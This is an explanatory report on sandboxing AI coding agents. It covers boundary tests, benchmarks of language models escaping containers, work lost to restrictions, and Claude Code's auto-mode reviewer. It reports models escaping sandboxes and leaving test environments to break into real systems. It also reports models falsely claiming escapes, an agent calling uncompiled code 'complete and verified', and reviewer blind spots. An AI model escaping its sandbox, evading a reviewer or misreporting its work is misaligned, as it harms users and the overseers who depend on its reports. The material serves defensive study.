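The rules also took a lot of work to maintain. The denylist protected only two paths, but four revisions over five weeks expanded it from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added none, but extended the rules for 15 commands to a protected file, because their earlier rules had covered only the protected directory.

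An administrator could install kernel rules that depend on which program is reading a file, but the compiler's output would still reach the agent. Ordinary users can set up a broker instead. A second user account holds the protected files and builds the solver from instructions that the agent can't edit. The agent submits its code and receives a filtered result.

How much the broker leaks depends on how it filters compiler output, because an error message may quote the line the compiler rejects. If the broker returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent doesn't get the error messages it needs to correct errors, which was the reason for using the broker. Roy recommends a broker if the protected files are stable and separate from the code being edited. Roy has left the compiler route open in the existing setup, accepting that error messages may reveal some protected lines.

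## Testing that the boundary holds

Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes on decoy files and mostly inferred the rest. Ana's policy is also based on documentation so far. To find out whether it protects her home directory, she has to check that the sandbox is on, blocks what it should, and still allows the work she wants done. She would need different evidence to tell whether a capable agent could break out anyway.

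A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence of a good answer to the others. A sandbox can be running with a policy that lets the agent read her SSH key. A sandbox that blocked access to every file would pass any test of what it blocks, but no agent could work in it. And a policy that stops ordinary commands may not stop an agent that looks for a flaw in the kernel.

### Whether a command ran inside the sandbox

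Even after a sandbox has started, some commands can still run outside it. Claude Code lets users list commands that always run outside the sandbox, and Claude may retry a blocked command there. Anthropic tells users who are testing the sandbox to decline such a retry, but in the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs before anyone can decline it. In other modes, an allow rule that matches the command may also approve the retry. It is safer to turn off these retries for the test and check that none of the test commands match the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

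Ana also has to ask Claude to run the commands. If she types them herself at Claude Code's shell prompt, they usually run outside the sandbox, so the result doesn't show whether the sandbox works.

A program can also look for signs of the sandbox from inside. *Verification checks* describes how claude-sandbox, an open-source project that runs Claude Code under bubblewrap, does this. It looks for an environment variable that its launcher sets, then reads the kernel's record of the process to confirm that, for example, the process has no administrator privileges. The kernel's record is better evidence because any program can set an environment variable.

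### Probes that run before the agent starts

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, wanted to measure how security restrictions affect coding agents' work, so they first had to be sure that the restrictions were in force. Their plugin, Boundary-Bench, adds limits on network access, file access and privileges to an existing benchmark of command-line tasks. Before the agent starts, it runs three kinds of probe:

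- Direct probes try the operations that each restriction should deny.
- Adversarial probes try to get around a restriction, for example through a child process or another network route.
- Enablement probes try operations that the policy permits, which should succeed.

If a required probe fails, Boundary-Bench discards the attempt and replaces the sandbox with a new one. It also stops if it can't set up a restriction, instead of running the agent without that restriction. A faulty sandbox therefore never counts against the agent. The suite deletes its own files before the agent begins and checks that they are gone.

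People who test a sandbox by hand are probably most likely to skip the enablement probes, which check that permitted actions work. In Claude Code, for example, `.` in a list of readable paths means the project directory if the list is in the project's settings, but Claude Code's own settings directory if it is in the user's settings, according to Anthropic. If someone blocks HOME and puts the exception for the project in the user's settings, the sandbox will block everything they wanted blocked, but it will also stop their commands from reading the project.

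Passing all the probes shows only that the sandbox enforces the policy it was given. Boundary-Bench's strictest policy leaves files readable everywhere because it is meant to prevent tampering, so a sandbox could pass every probe and still let an agent read a private key. Davidovich and colleagues say they measured how the policy affects performance, not how effective it is as security.

### A test of access to the home directory

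Ana's policy refuses `/home/ana` and permits `/home/ana/shop`. She can test it with a harmless marked file:

1. In an ordinary terminal, she creates the directory `/home/ana/boundary-test` and saves a file there that contains a random phrase. She doesn't tell the agent the phrase, because a model that knew it could repeat it without opening the file.
2. In the project, she writes a short script that tries to list the directory, read the file, create a second file beside it and add a line to the first. The script uses full paths and prints the result of each attempt.
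3. She runs the script in the ordinary terminal, where all four attempts should succeed. She then deletes the second file and restores the first.
4. She asks the agent to make the same four attempts with its shell tool, and then to run the script, so that child processes make them too.
5. Back in the ordinary terminal, she checks that the marked file hasn't changed and that there is no second file.
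6. She asks the agent to create, read and change a file in the project, checks from outside that the file is there, and has the agent run the project's tests.

The results depend on whether the sandbox limits only writing or reading as well:

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Only writing limited | Reading of HOME refused too |
|---|---|---|
| List the directory | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read the marked file | Succeeds | Fails |
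| Create a second file | Fails | Fails |
| Change the marked file | Fails | Fails |
| Create and change a file in the project | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Claude Code's default policy should produce the middle column. Its documentation includes a probe in which Claude tries to create a file in the home directory, which corresponds to the third row, where the two policies give the same result. The probe quickly shows whether the sandbox is on and limiting writes, but it doesn't test reads, so Ana's setup could pass even if her SSH key were readable. Anthropic does describe a read test for masked credentials, in which the user asks Claude to print the masked file. This should show a placeholder on Linux and fail on macOS.

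Ana checks the disk from outside because the messages she sees inside can mislead her in either direction. If the sandbox provides a temporary home directory, a new file may seem to save normally and then vanish with the sandbox, without ever reaching her real directory. A program can also change a file and then print an error about something else. (ShellSieve judged commands by their effects too.)

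These steps don't test Claude Code's built-in file tools, so Ana should also ask the agent to read and change the marked file with those tools. She should record those results separately.

### Error messages and false passes

An error message from a probe looks like proof that the sandbox refused it, but each of the usual messages has other possible causes:

| Message | What it shows | Other possible causes |
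|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | Something refused access to the path | Ordinary file permissions; a file that belongs to another user |
| Read-only file system | The path is on a mount that the command can't write to | A disk that is read-only for everyone |
| No such file or directory | The command found nothing at that path | A mistyped path; a file that nobody created; an unexpected value of HOME |

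"Read-only file system" is the most specific of the three messages, but it applies only to writes. Boundary-Bench's strict policy produces this message when an agent tries to change a protected file it can still read.

"No such file or directory" is the hardest to interpret. claude-sandbox counts it as an expected result for paths that the sandbox hides, which is reasonable if the file exists outside the sandbox. But if nobody created the file, the same message would appear without a sandbox. Ana rules this out by running the script in the ordinary terminal, under the same account and with the same full paths. If the script can read the file there but not in the agent's session, the cause can't be a missing file or a wrong owner.

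A wrong HOME value can produce a false pass even when the marked file exists. Suppose the harness sets HOME to a substitute directory for commands, and Ana's script looks for the file under HOME instead of `/home/ana`. The script finds nothing there, so she concludes that her real home directory is protected, although commands may still be able to reach it by its full path.

A wrong value of HOME can also affect the policy, because Claude Code replaces `~/` at the start of a sandbox path with that value. If HOME is wrong when the rule takes effect, a rule that denies access to `~/` blocks the wrong directory. A test that also relies on HOME tries that same directory and is refused, even though the user's real home directory, `/home/ana`, is still accessible. Writing out the full path in the test exposes the error.

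A check for missing secrets can pass even if the sandbox removed nothing. Of claude-sandbox's 18 fixed checks, one passes if a particular access-token variable is empty, and another passes if a directory for container secrets is empty. Both would also pass on a new computer that never held any secrets. To test whether the sandbox removes a token, Ana has to set a dummy one first.

A false pass can also come from the harness or the model. A command rule may block the probe before it starts, leaving the kernel's restrictions untested. The model may decline to run the probe, or report a result without running it. Ana should therefore read the shell tool's output instead of the model's summary, to confirm that the operating system refused the access.

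### Language models that try to escape

Ana's test doesn't show what an agent could do if it were trying to get out. claude-sandbox partly tests for this. Once its fixed checks pass, it has Claude think up ten attempts to break out and classifies each as blocked, escaped or inconclusive. One escape makes the whole run fail, but an inconclusive attempt doesn't, so an automated build that looks only at pass or fail would accept a run in which all ten were inconclusive. Even if all ten are blocked, the run rules out only the attempts Claude happened to think of.

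The most systematic measurements come from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the University of Oxford. It introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which the model had a shell inside a Linux container running in a virtual machine. Each setup had a known weakness: a careless setting, an excessive privilege, or an old flaw in the kernel or container software. The researchers told the model to escape but not what the weakness was.

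An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of a secret file stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. This strict criterion was necessary because some models claimed successes they hadn't achieved. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failed attempts. A model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine.

Each model had five attempts at each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens of text per attempt. The researchers later tested four newer models with up to 100 million tokens. I estimated the last four rates below from the reported number of failed attempts by these models, assuming each model made all 90 attempts.

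| Model | Token budget per attempt | Attempts that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

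The 95% intervals for the first five models are roughly ±7 to ±10 percentage points. The paper also reports 56% for Opus 4.5 in its later results, without explaining the difference.

Marchand and colleagues describe the benchmark as saturated because Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task. They compare this 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, but the first figure is the share of tasks with at least one success in five attempts, and the second is the share of all attempts that succeeded. Mythos Preview also had forty times the token budget. The newer models did much better, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the larger budget.

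The researchers planted a weakness in every container, so these rates don't measure the chance that an agent would escape from a carefully configured one. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful breakout in the original tests used a previously disclosed vulnerability. Correct settings and installing updates promptly should therefore close most of these routes. But correct settings seem hard to achieve. During development, models found four ways out that the designers hadn't intended and had to close.

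The results also concern containers, whereas Ana uses a process sandbox. A kernel flaw could affect her too, but container configuration mistakes mostly differ from mistakes in a list of paths. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

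Other benchmarks with similar names measure different things. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes two of them. RedCode uses more than 4,000 cases to test whether an agent will run or write code already known to be risky. This measures the agent's willingness, and an agent that refuses might still be able to escape. SandboxEval runs untrusted code in a test environment and checks for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. It is closer to Ana's test because it examines the environment rather than the model's skill.

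Researchers can also judge a sandbox without asking a model to attack it. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares the software that sandboxes run on by how much of the kernel a confined program can reach, which vulnerabilities people have reported, how quickly developers fix them, and how thoroughly automated tools search for new ones. It rates gVisor strongest on five of six measures. gVisor handles many of a program's system calls itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. None of the three gVisor vulnerabilities reported during the study period allowed an escape. Three is a small number, but this kind of evidence covers the sandbox software itself, which tests of Ana's settings can't assess.

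### Why a failed escape proves little

Agents can repeatedly fail to escape a container that isn't secure. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each made 25 attempts across the five hardest tasks, and all 50 failed, although the researchers had written working solutions confirming that each container could be escaped. A few months later, Mythos Preview escaped from each of the five at least once.

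Part of the problem is the number of attempts. If a model escapes with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A run of failures with no escape therefore rules out only fairly high values of *p*:

| Attempts, all failed | Highest escape rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even a 1% escape rate may be too high if someone can keep trying. An agent with that rate has a 63% chance of escaping at least once in 100 attempts. Many attempts in the original tests cost about one dollar each, so 100 of them would cost about $100.

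The calculation also applies only to the model, instructions and token budget that were tested. Across the whole set of tasks, each tenfold increase in the budget raised success by about the same amount. But a model may make no visible progress on a particular vulnerability until it has a much larger budget, so Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of success at a given budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability.

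GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2's low score may therefore partly reflect stopping early, although Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training made it less skilled. When told about the weakness, Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, but GPT-5 hardly improved. An attacker who tells the agent about a known flaw could therefore succeed more often than the rates without hints suggest.

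Other attempts fail because the agent crashes the sandbox. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the container or the virtual machine stopped responding. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for a monitored server, but a developer whose sandbox has frozen may restart it and let the agent continue.

Failed escapes are more informative with a control, as in Ana's test. A tester can plant a weakness in one copy of the sandbox and leave another copy unchanged. If the model finds the planted weakness but can't escape from the unchanged copy, the tester knows that it was capable of escaping and was trying to. The failure is then evidence that the unchanged copy has no weaknesses of similar difficulty, though it may still have harder ones.

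In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments during cyber evaluations and broke into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's July disclosure and an August report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that designers of security tests shouldn't count on an agent to attempt the intended task, and should keep testing the surrounding barriers against the agents they contain. Test results for one model may not hold for the next.

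Most developers can't run that kind of evaluation for every new model, but Ana can repeat her own test in a few minutes. She should rerun it after an update to the harness or the operating system, and whenever she edits the policy. Claude Code applies changes to the sandbox's path lists during a session, so test results from the start of the session may no longer apply to the policy in force at the end.

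## What a strict sandbox costs in completed work

Ana's test ends with the agent running her project's tests inside the sandbox. If they pass, she knows that her policy allows one routine job, but not how it will affect the next hundred. Davidovich and colleagues built Boundary-Bench to measure that effect. In August 2026, they reported how often twelve model-harness pairs completed the same tasks under three policies, and how much the attempts cost.

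### Three policies for the same 89 tasks

Davidovich and colleagues took their tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as recovering lost Git commits or compiling old software. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, which has 89 tasks inspired by real work, each with a reference solution and automatic tests. According to Harbor, version 2.1 modifies 26 of those tasks, partly to fix bugs.

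Each pair attempted each task three times under each policy, which makes 3,204 attempts per policy:

- Under the control policy, the agent is root, the administrator account on Linux. It can write anywhere and connect to any site.
- Under the non-root policy, the agent has an ordinary account and can't become root. The researchers add no other limits on files or the internet.
- Under full restriction, the agent has an ordinary account with fewer privileges still. It can connect to 205 listed domains and write only to listed directories.

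Under full restriction, the agent can write to the working directories `/app` and `/workspace`, and to `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`, which hold temporary data. In its home directory, it can write to `~/.cache`, `~/.config`, `~/.local` and the harness's directory, such as `~/.claude`. The rest of the home directory and the operating system's directories are read-only. The policy doesn't restrict reading.

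The path allowlist restricts only writes, as in most coding agents. It is looser than the defaults of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which don't normally let commands write to the caches and settings in the home directory, so a build that worked in Boundary-Bench could fail under those defaults.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions. They encountered them only as ordinary errors, after the probes had confirmed that each restriction worked.

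### Results for the twelve pairs

Every pair completed fewer tasks under full restriction, and every pair cost more to run:

| Model | Success, control | Success, non-root | Success, full restriction | Cost, full restriction vs control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | +23.0% |
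| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | +30.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | +35.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | +34.4% |

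The drop in success rate ranges from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Grok 4.5 also had by far the largest rise in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest and lost 18.0 points. Each model attempted each task only three times, so small differences between models mean little. The rise in cost also depends on the harness. Under full restriction, Grok 4.5's cost rose by 167% in its usual harness, Grok Build, but by about 100% in Codex.

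These figures include seven tasks that are impossible under full restriction. Six require the agent to install or configure something in a directory that is now read-only, and the other needs a dataset from a blocked site. The researchers found these tasks by running each reference solution under the policy. Fifty solutions still worked, and they wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy for another 32 tasks, for a total of 82 solvable tasks.

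Five automatic tests looked for a finished program only where root would have put it. In one task, the agents had built the program correctly in the workspace, but the original test failed all 36 attempts. The corrected test passed 80.6% of them. A company's own build scripts could have the same flaw and report a missing file as the agent's error.

### How much of the loss comes from removing root

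On the 82 solvable tasks, with the corrected tests, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Full restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The strictest policy lowered success by 7.4 points in all. Moving the agents from root to an ordinary account, without any path allowlist, accounted for 5.6 of those points (72.5 − 66.9). The policy's other restrictions accounted for the remaining 1.8 (66.9 − 65.1). The pattern is similar on all 89 tasks, where the average loss is 14.3 points, 12.3 of them from the change to an ordinary account.

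The 1.8-point difference can't be attributed to the path allowlist alone, because the researchers added the read-only directories, the network allowlist and the extra privilege limits in a single step. The difference is also small compared with the variation between runs of a single pair. Four of the twelve pairs succeeded slightly more often under full restriction than under the non-root policy, which is more likely due to chance than to having fewer options.

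The split also depends on the order in which the researchers added the restrictions. An agent usually needs both root and write access to system directories to install a system package, so removing either one stops it. The researchers removed root first, so the whole loss was attributed to removing root. If they had first made those directories read-only for an agent that still had root, much of that loss would have been attributed to file limits.

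For Ana, their order is the relevant one. Her agent already runs under her own account, which isn't root, so she has already paid most of the 7.4 points without using a sandbox. (If she lets the agent use her administrator password, she hasn't.)

On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, the average attempt under the non-root policy cost 1.75 times as much as the control, and under full restriction it cost 2.59 times as much. The extra restrictions therefore seem to add work for agents more often than they make them fail.

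### Workarounds, timeouts and wrong answers

When a restriction blocks the usual method, the agent normally looks for another. Davidovich and colleagues measured the effect on two tasks: compiling CompCert, a C compiler, and training an image classifier with an old machine-learning library. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on each task 100 times under a control policy and 100 times under full restriction. Full restriction roughly tripled the median cost of a run on both tasks. Success stayed at about 84% on the compiler task but fell from 90% to 29% on the classifier.

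The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and attributed 97% of the added cost to workarounds. When the sandbox blocked them, the agents built their tools from source or found substitute data. A failed run cost about as much as a successful one, so the user often pays for the whole workaround even though the task fails.

Across the 82 tasks, about 59% of the extra failures under full restriction were timeouts, and 37% were wrong solutions. The open-weight models, which used the Terminus-2 harness, accounted for most of the extra timeouts. Almost all the extra failures of the models in Codex were wrong solutions submitted within the time limit. A wrong solution is probably worse for a developer, because a timeout is easy to notice.

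Agents seldom stopped early, but the study counts a failed run as an early stop only if it is among the shortest tenth of runs on that task. If an agent works for a while, gives up and submits something anyway, the study counts the run as a wrong solution.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a Java file and tried to compile the project, but the build failed because the sandbox had no network access. The model correctly identified the cause, then reread its file, declared it "complete and verified" and submitted code that had never compiled. The paper attributes this outcome to the model's decision to stop checking, since every model met the same obstacle. That is fair, but a working build would also have given the model a chance to see its error.

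An agent can pass a task without doing the work. One of the seven impossible tasks in Boundary-Bench asks for the number of tokens in a dataset that the agent can't download. Thirteen attempts under full restriction passed because the agent submitted the exact number, perhaps from memory, and the automatic test checked only the number.

### Which restrictions the agents hit

The researchers counted the operations that the policy blocked in the 2,051 attempts under full restriction for which they had complete records. In 675 of these attempts, about a third, the policy blocked at least one operation.

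| Restriction | Refused operations | Attempts affected | Average per affected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 500 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 392 | 283 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Network refusals make up 90.5% of the total, but that figure exaggerates their importance. The researchers estimate that 62% of them were repeated requests to a site after an earlier refusal, and package installers often retry without any decision by the model. The network limit affected about three times as many attempts as the file limit.

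Much of this is due to the domain list. The reference solutions for 36 of the 89 tasks use the network. Together they need 30 domains, and the allowlist included nine of them. The researchers didn't add the other 21 because they didn't want to tailor the list to the tasks, though a longer list would have produced fewer refusals.

File limits caused the fewest refusals, but the counts don't show how much each refusal hindered the agent's work. One refused write can lead an agent to rebuild a compiler, while 50 refused downloads may all come from a single installer retrying. The counts also miss cases where an agent expects a restriction and avoids it.

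### Tasks whose usual solution no longer works

Most of the damage falls on the 32 tasks whose reference solution failed under the policy:

| | Reference solution still works (50 tasks) | New solution needed (32 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Success, control | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Success, full restriction | 71.8% | 54.5% |
| Average cost compared with control | 1.14 times | 2.59 times |
| Attempts with a refusal | 14.4% | 51.6% |

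The two groups of tasks were about equally difficult without restrictions. Under full restriction, success on the 50 tasks fell by 2.0 points, which can't be distinguished from chance, while success on the other 32 fell by 15.8 points. When an agent did solve one of those 32, it used 70% more tokens than in successful control runs of the same task.

This is the most useful result for choosing a policy because it suggests an inexpensive test. Davidovich and colleagues could identify the affected tasks before running any agent. Ana has no reference solution for next week's work, but she can run her build command and test suite inside the sandbox herself. If they fail, her agent will probably spend time and money on the same obstacle.

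In about 26 of the 32 tasks, the reference solution fails while installing or building software. Terminal-Bench's containers often lack the necessary tools, whereas Ana's laptop already has the compiler and most of the packages for her project. Boundary-Bench may therefore overstate how much of her ordinary work a sandbox would prevent. If she also blocks reads in her home directory, which none of Boundary-Bench's policies did, its estimate may be too low.

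All these results come from one benchmark, with every model set to high reasoning effort. The four researchers work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the study. They did not measure the security benefit, so readers can't compare the 7.4 points with the number of leaks or deletions the policy would have prevented.

### Other measurements from 2026

In the benchmark that they used for command lists, Zhu and colleagues also tested limits on files and the network. They scored completed work and successful attacks by the individual checks within each task:

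| Restriction | Work checks passed, off | Work checks passed, on | Attack checks that succeeded, off | Attack checks that succeeded, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path limits | 81.6% | 81.9% | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| No network, or listed sites only | 90.9% | 66.4% | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% | 35.8% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

Each restriction had its own two to four tasks, so the rows don't show which one is best in general, only why some restrictions led to more lost work than others. Of the 162 work checks lost to the network restriction, 161 required a network connection. Of the 367 lost to read-only mode, 347 required the agent to save a change. The tasks for path limits could be completed inside the permitted directories, so there was little legitimate work for those limits to block.

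The average for path limits also hides a large difference between harnesses. In Codex, the limits reduced successful attack checks from 40 of 40 to none, and the agent passed slightly more work checks than before. This is good evidence that a path allowlist can prevent harm with almost no loss of completed work when the work stays within the permitted paths. In Claude Code, 39 of 40 attack checks succeeded with or without the limits. The work didn't suffer there either, but that is expected when the limits block almost nothing.

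Sometimes the wanted and unwanted actions need the same network connection. In one task, the agent had to install packages, and the installation would also have sent data to an attacker. Blocking the network prevented both the leak and the installation. Claude Code's score for completed work on that task fell from 96% to 76%.

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a small local model on harmless tasks in a sandbox without network access. It completed 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Every lost run required the agent to upload a report, and the second set lost a larger share because more of its runs required uploads. Any single figure for the work lost to sandboxing therefore depends on how many of the chosen tasks need something the sandbox blocks.

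Results also depend on whether researchers count single operations or finished jobs. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a much stricter macOS prototype that prevents programs started by the agent from opening network connections or starting other programs. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations (93%) but only 4 of 7 complete workflows, because one refused step can make a whole job fail. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 93% per step, an eight-step job would succeed about 56% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, and seven workflows are a very small sample, but a sandbox that allows nearly every operation can still be frustrating to use.

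### Why breakage leads people to switch the sandbox off

The agents in Boundary-Bench couldn't leave the sandbox, so they built workarounds, but a developer can turn the sandbox off. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. If the same build keeps failing, the harness may offer each time to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these repeated prompts push users to disable the sandbox completely, but their reports don't show how many do.

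A strict sandbox probably disrupts some projects far more than others. In Boundary-Bench, 48 of 88 tasks produced five or fewer refusals in total across all pairs and attempts, while five tasks accounted for more than half of all refusals. Developers whose projects resemble those 48 may hardly notice the sandbox, but someone whose build needs a blocked package server will run into it constantly and is much more likely to turn it off. Task completion could therefore fall by only a few points on average even if the sandbox is nearly unusable for a small group of users.

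Disabling the sandbox to fix a failed build removes limits that didn't cause the failure. If a build fails because it can't write to one cache directory, adding that directory to the allowlist fixes the build and still protects the developer's shell settings. But the developer first has to work out that the sandbox caused the failure, which isn't clear from an error such as "Permission denied". Disabling the sandbox takes one setting and works immediately, whichever path was missing from the allowlist.

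### Preparing dependencies beforehand

Many blocked solutions fail during installation, so a developer can avoid much of the breakage by installing tools and packages before the agent starts. The agent then only has to read them, and most sandboxes that restrict only writes allow that.

Some benchmarks already work this way. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives agents real programming tasks in a container without network access. The container includes the compilers and a cache of the project's packages. The prompt tells the agent that it is offline and how to start any database or other service that the tests need. Ana could put the same two facts in her project's instructions so that the agent doesn't spend an hour working them out from error messages.

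Installing packages in advance isn't enough for some tasks, because the task is to change the packages. *VulnBump* (2026) asks agents to replace vulnerable packages with safer versions, in a container where they can write only to the repository and a scratch directory. Its designers installed each project's existing packages in advance but left the package servers reachable so that agents could download the new versions. They blocked GitHub to keep agents from finding the official fix, so they had to supply one build tool that normally downloads itself from there. Two projects still needed GitHub during setup, and the designers exempted them from the block.

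The evidence that preparation helps is mostly indirect, because it comes from where the agents in Boundary-Bench got stuck rather than from a comparison of the same tasks with and without prepared packages. Preparation also carries a risk, because installing a package can run its author's code. If Ana installs it in her ordinary terminal, that code runs with all her rights, as the malicious build script did in the example from Zhong and colleagues. She would be safer installing the packages inside a sandbox that can reach the package server and write to a separate cache, then starting the agent without network access and with that cache read-only.

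## Combining a sandbox with selective confirmation

Ana can install her project's packages in advance, but eventually a command will need something her sandbox blocks. Most products let commands run freely inside the sandbox and ask a person for approval only when a command needs to cross its boundary. This is a form of selective confirmation, which means requiring approval for only some actions. By default, OpenAI pairs Codex's sandbox with an approval policy that controls when Codex must stop and ask.

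### One refused write

Suppose Ana uses Zed, and her build tool tries to save compiled files in `/home/ana/.cache/shop-build`. The kernel blocks the write and the build fails. The agent then asks to run the build again with more access, and Zed requires it to give a reason, which appears in the prompt. The agent can ask to write to one path, to write anywhere, or to run without the sandbox. Ana can refuse, or grant the request for one tool action, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently.

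The build needs only one directory, but the possible answers differ in what else they let it do:

| Ana's answer | Save to the cache | Change `.bashrc` | Change Git's own files | Use the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No | No | No | No |
| Permit this path | Yes | No | No | No |
| Permit all writes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Run without the sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zed's sandbox lets commands read most files, so the build can read Ana's SSH key whichever answer she gives, but only the last answer lets it send the key somewhere.

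Permission for a path covers everything below it. If the agent asks for `/home/ana`, approval would let it add an attacker's key to Ana's SSH settings. Zed advises users to deny such a request and ask the agent for a narrower one.

A one-time permission ends with the build, but one for the whole conversation also applies to commands the agent runs later, perhaps after reading a web page with injected instructions. That risk may be reasonable for a cache that every build uses, but Ana should permit the path only once for an unfamiliar command.

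Some products mainly offer to rerun the whole command outside the sandbox. Ana can refuse, add the directory to the allowlist herself, and tell the agent to try again. In Claude Code, turning on the setting that blocks reads outside the working directories also makes Claude Code prompt the user before any rerun that needs approval, even in auto mode.

### What Claude Code's reviewer sees

In auto mode, a model takes Ana's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview for Team users. Soldani found that by 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

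Anthropic's original design let built-in tools read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project went to the reviewer unless a narrow allow rule covered them. Claude Code did not apply broader rules, such as one that approves every Python command, because they would have let the riskiest commands skip review.

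The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removed tool output, which is where injected text usually enters. The reviewer therefore couldn't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tried to cancel a job on a shared cluster, for example, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

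When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would become the default, it said it had started giving the reviewer extra information, such as the repository's current state when a command could discard uncommitted work.

The review has two stages. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block when in doubt, answers only yes or no. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, reasoning before it decides. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, according to Anthropic's November documentation.

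### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic has published results from several test sets. The first three rows come from its undated 2026 post on the design, and the last two from the August announcement.

| Test set | Cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
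| Dangerous commands from a study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after changes to the reviewer | Not given | 7% missed |

The 0.4% is one wrong block in 250 tool calls, and the agent can usually recover by trying something else. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of calls. The second stage removes most of those errors, but it also raises the share of missed overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%.

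That 17% is probably the most relevant figure for Ana, because it comes from things Claude Code really tried to do. It is also the least precise, because with only 52 cases the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, while the default in November was Claude Sonnet 5.

For the August announcement, Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effectiveness, though, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode.

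### A model's mistakes and a tired person's

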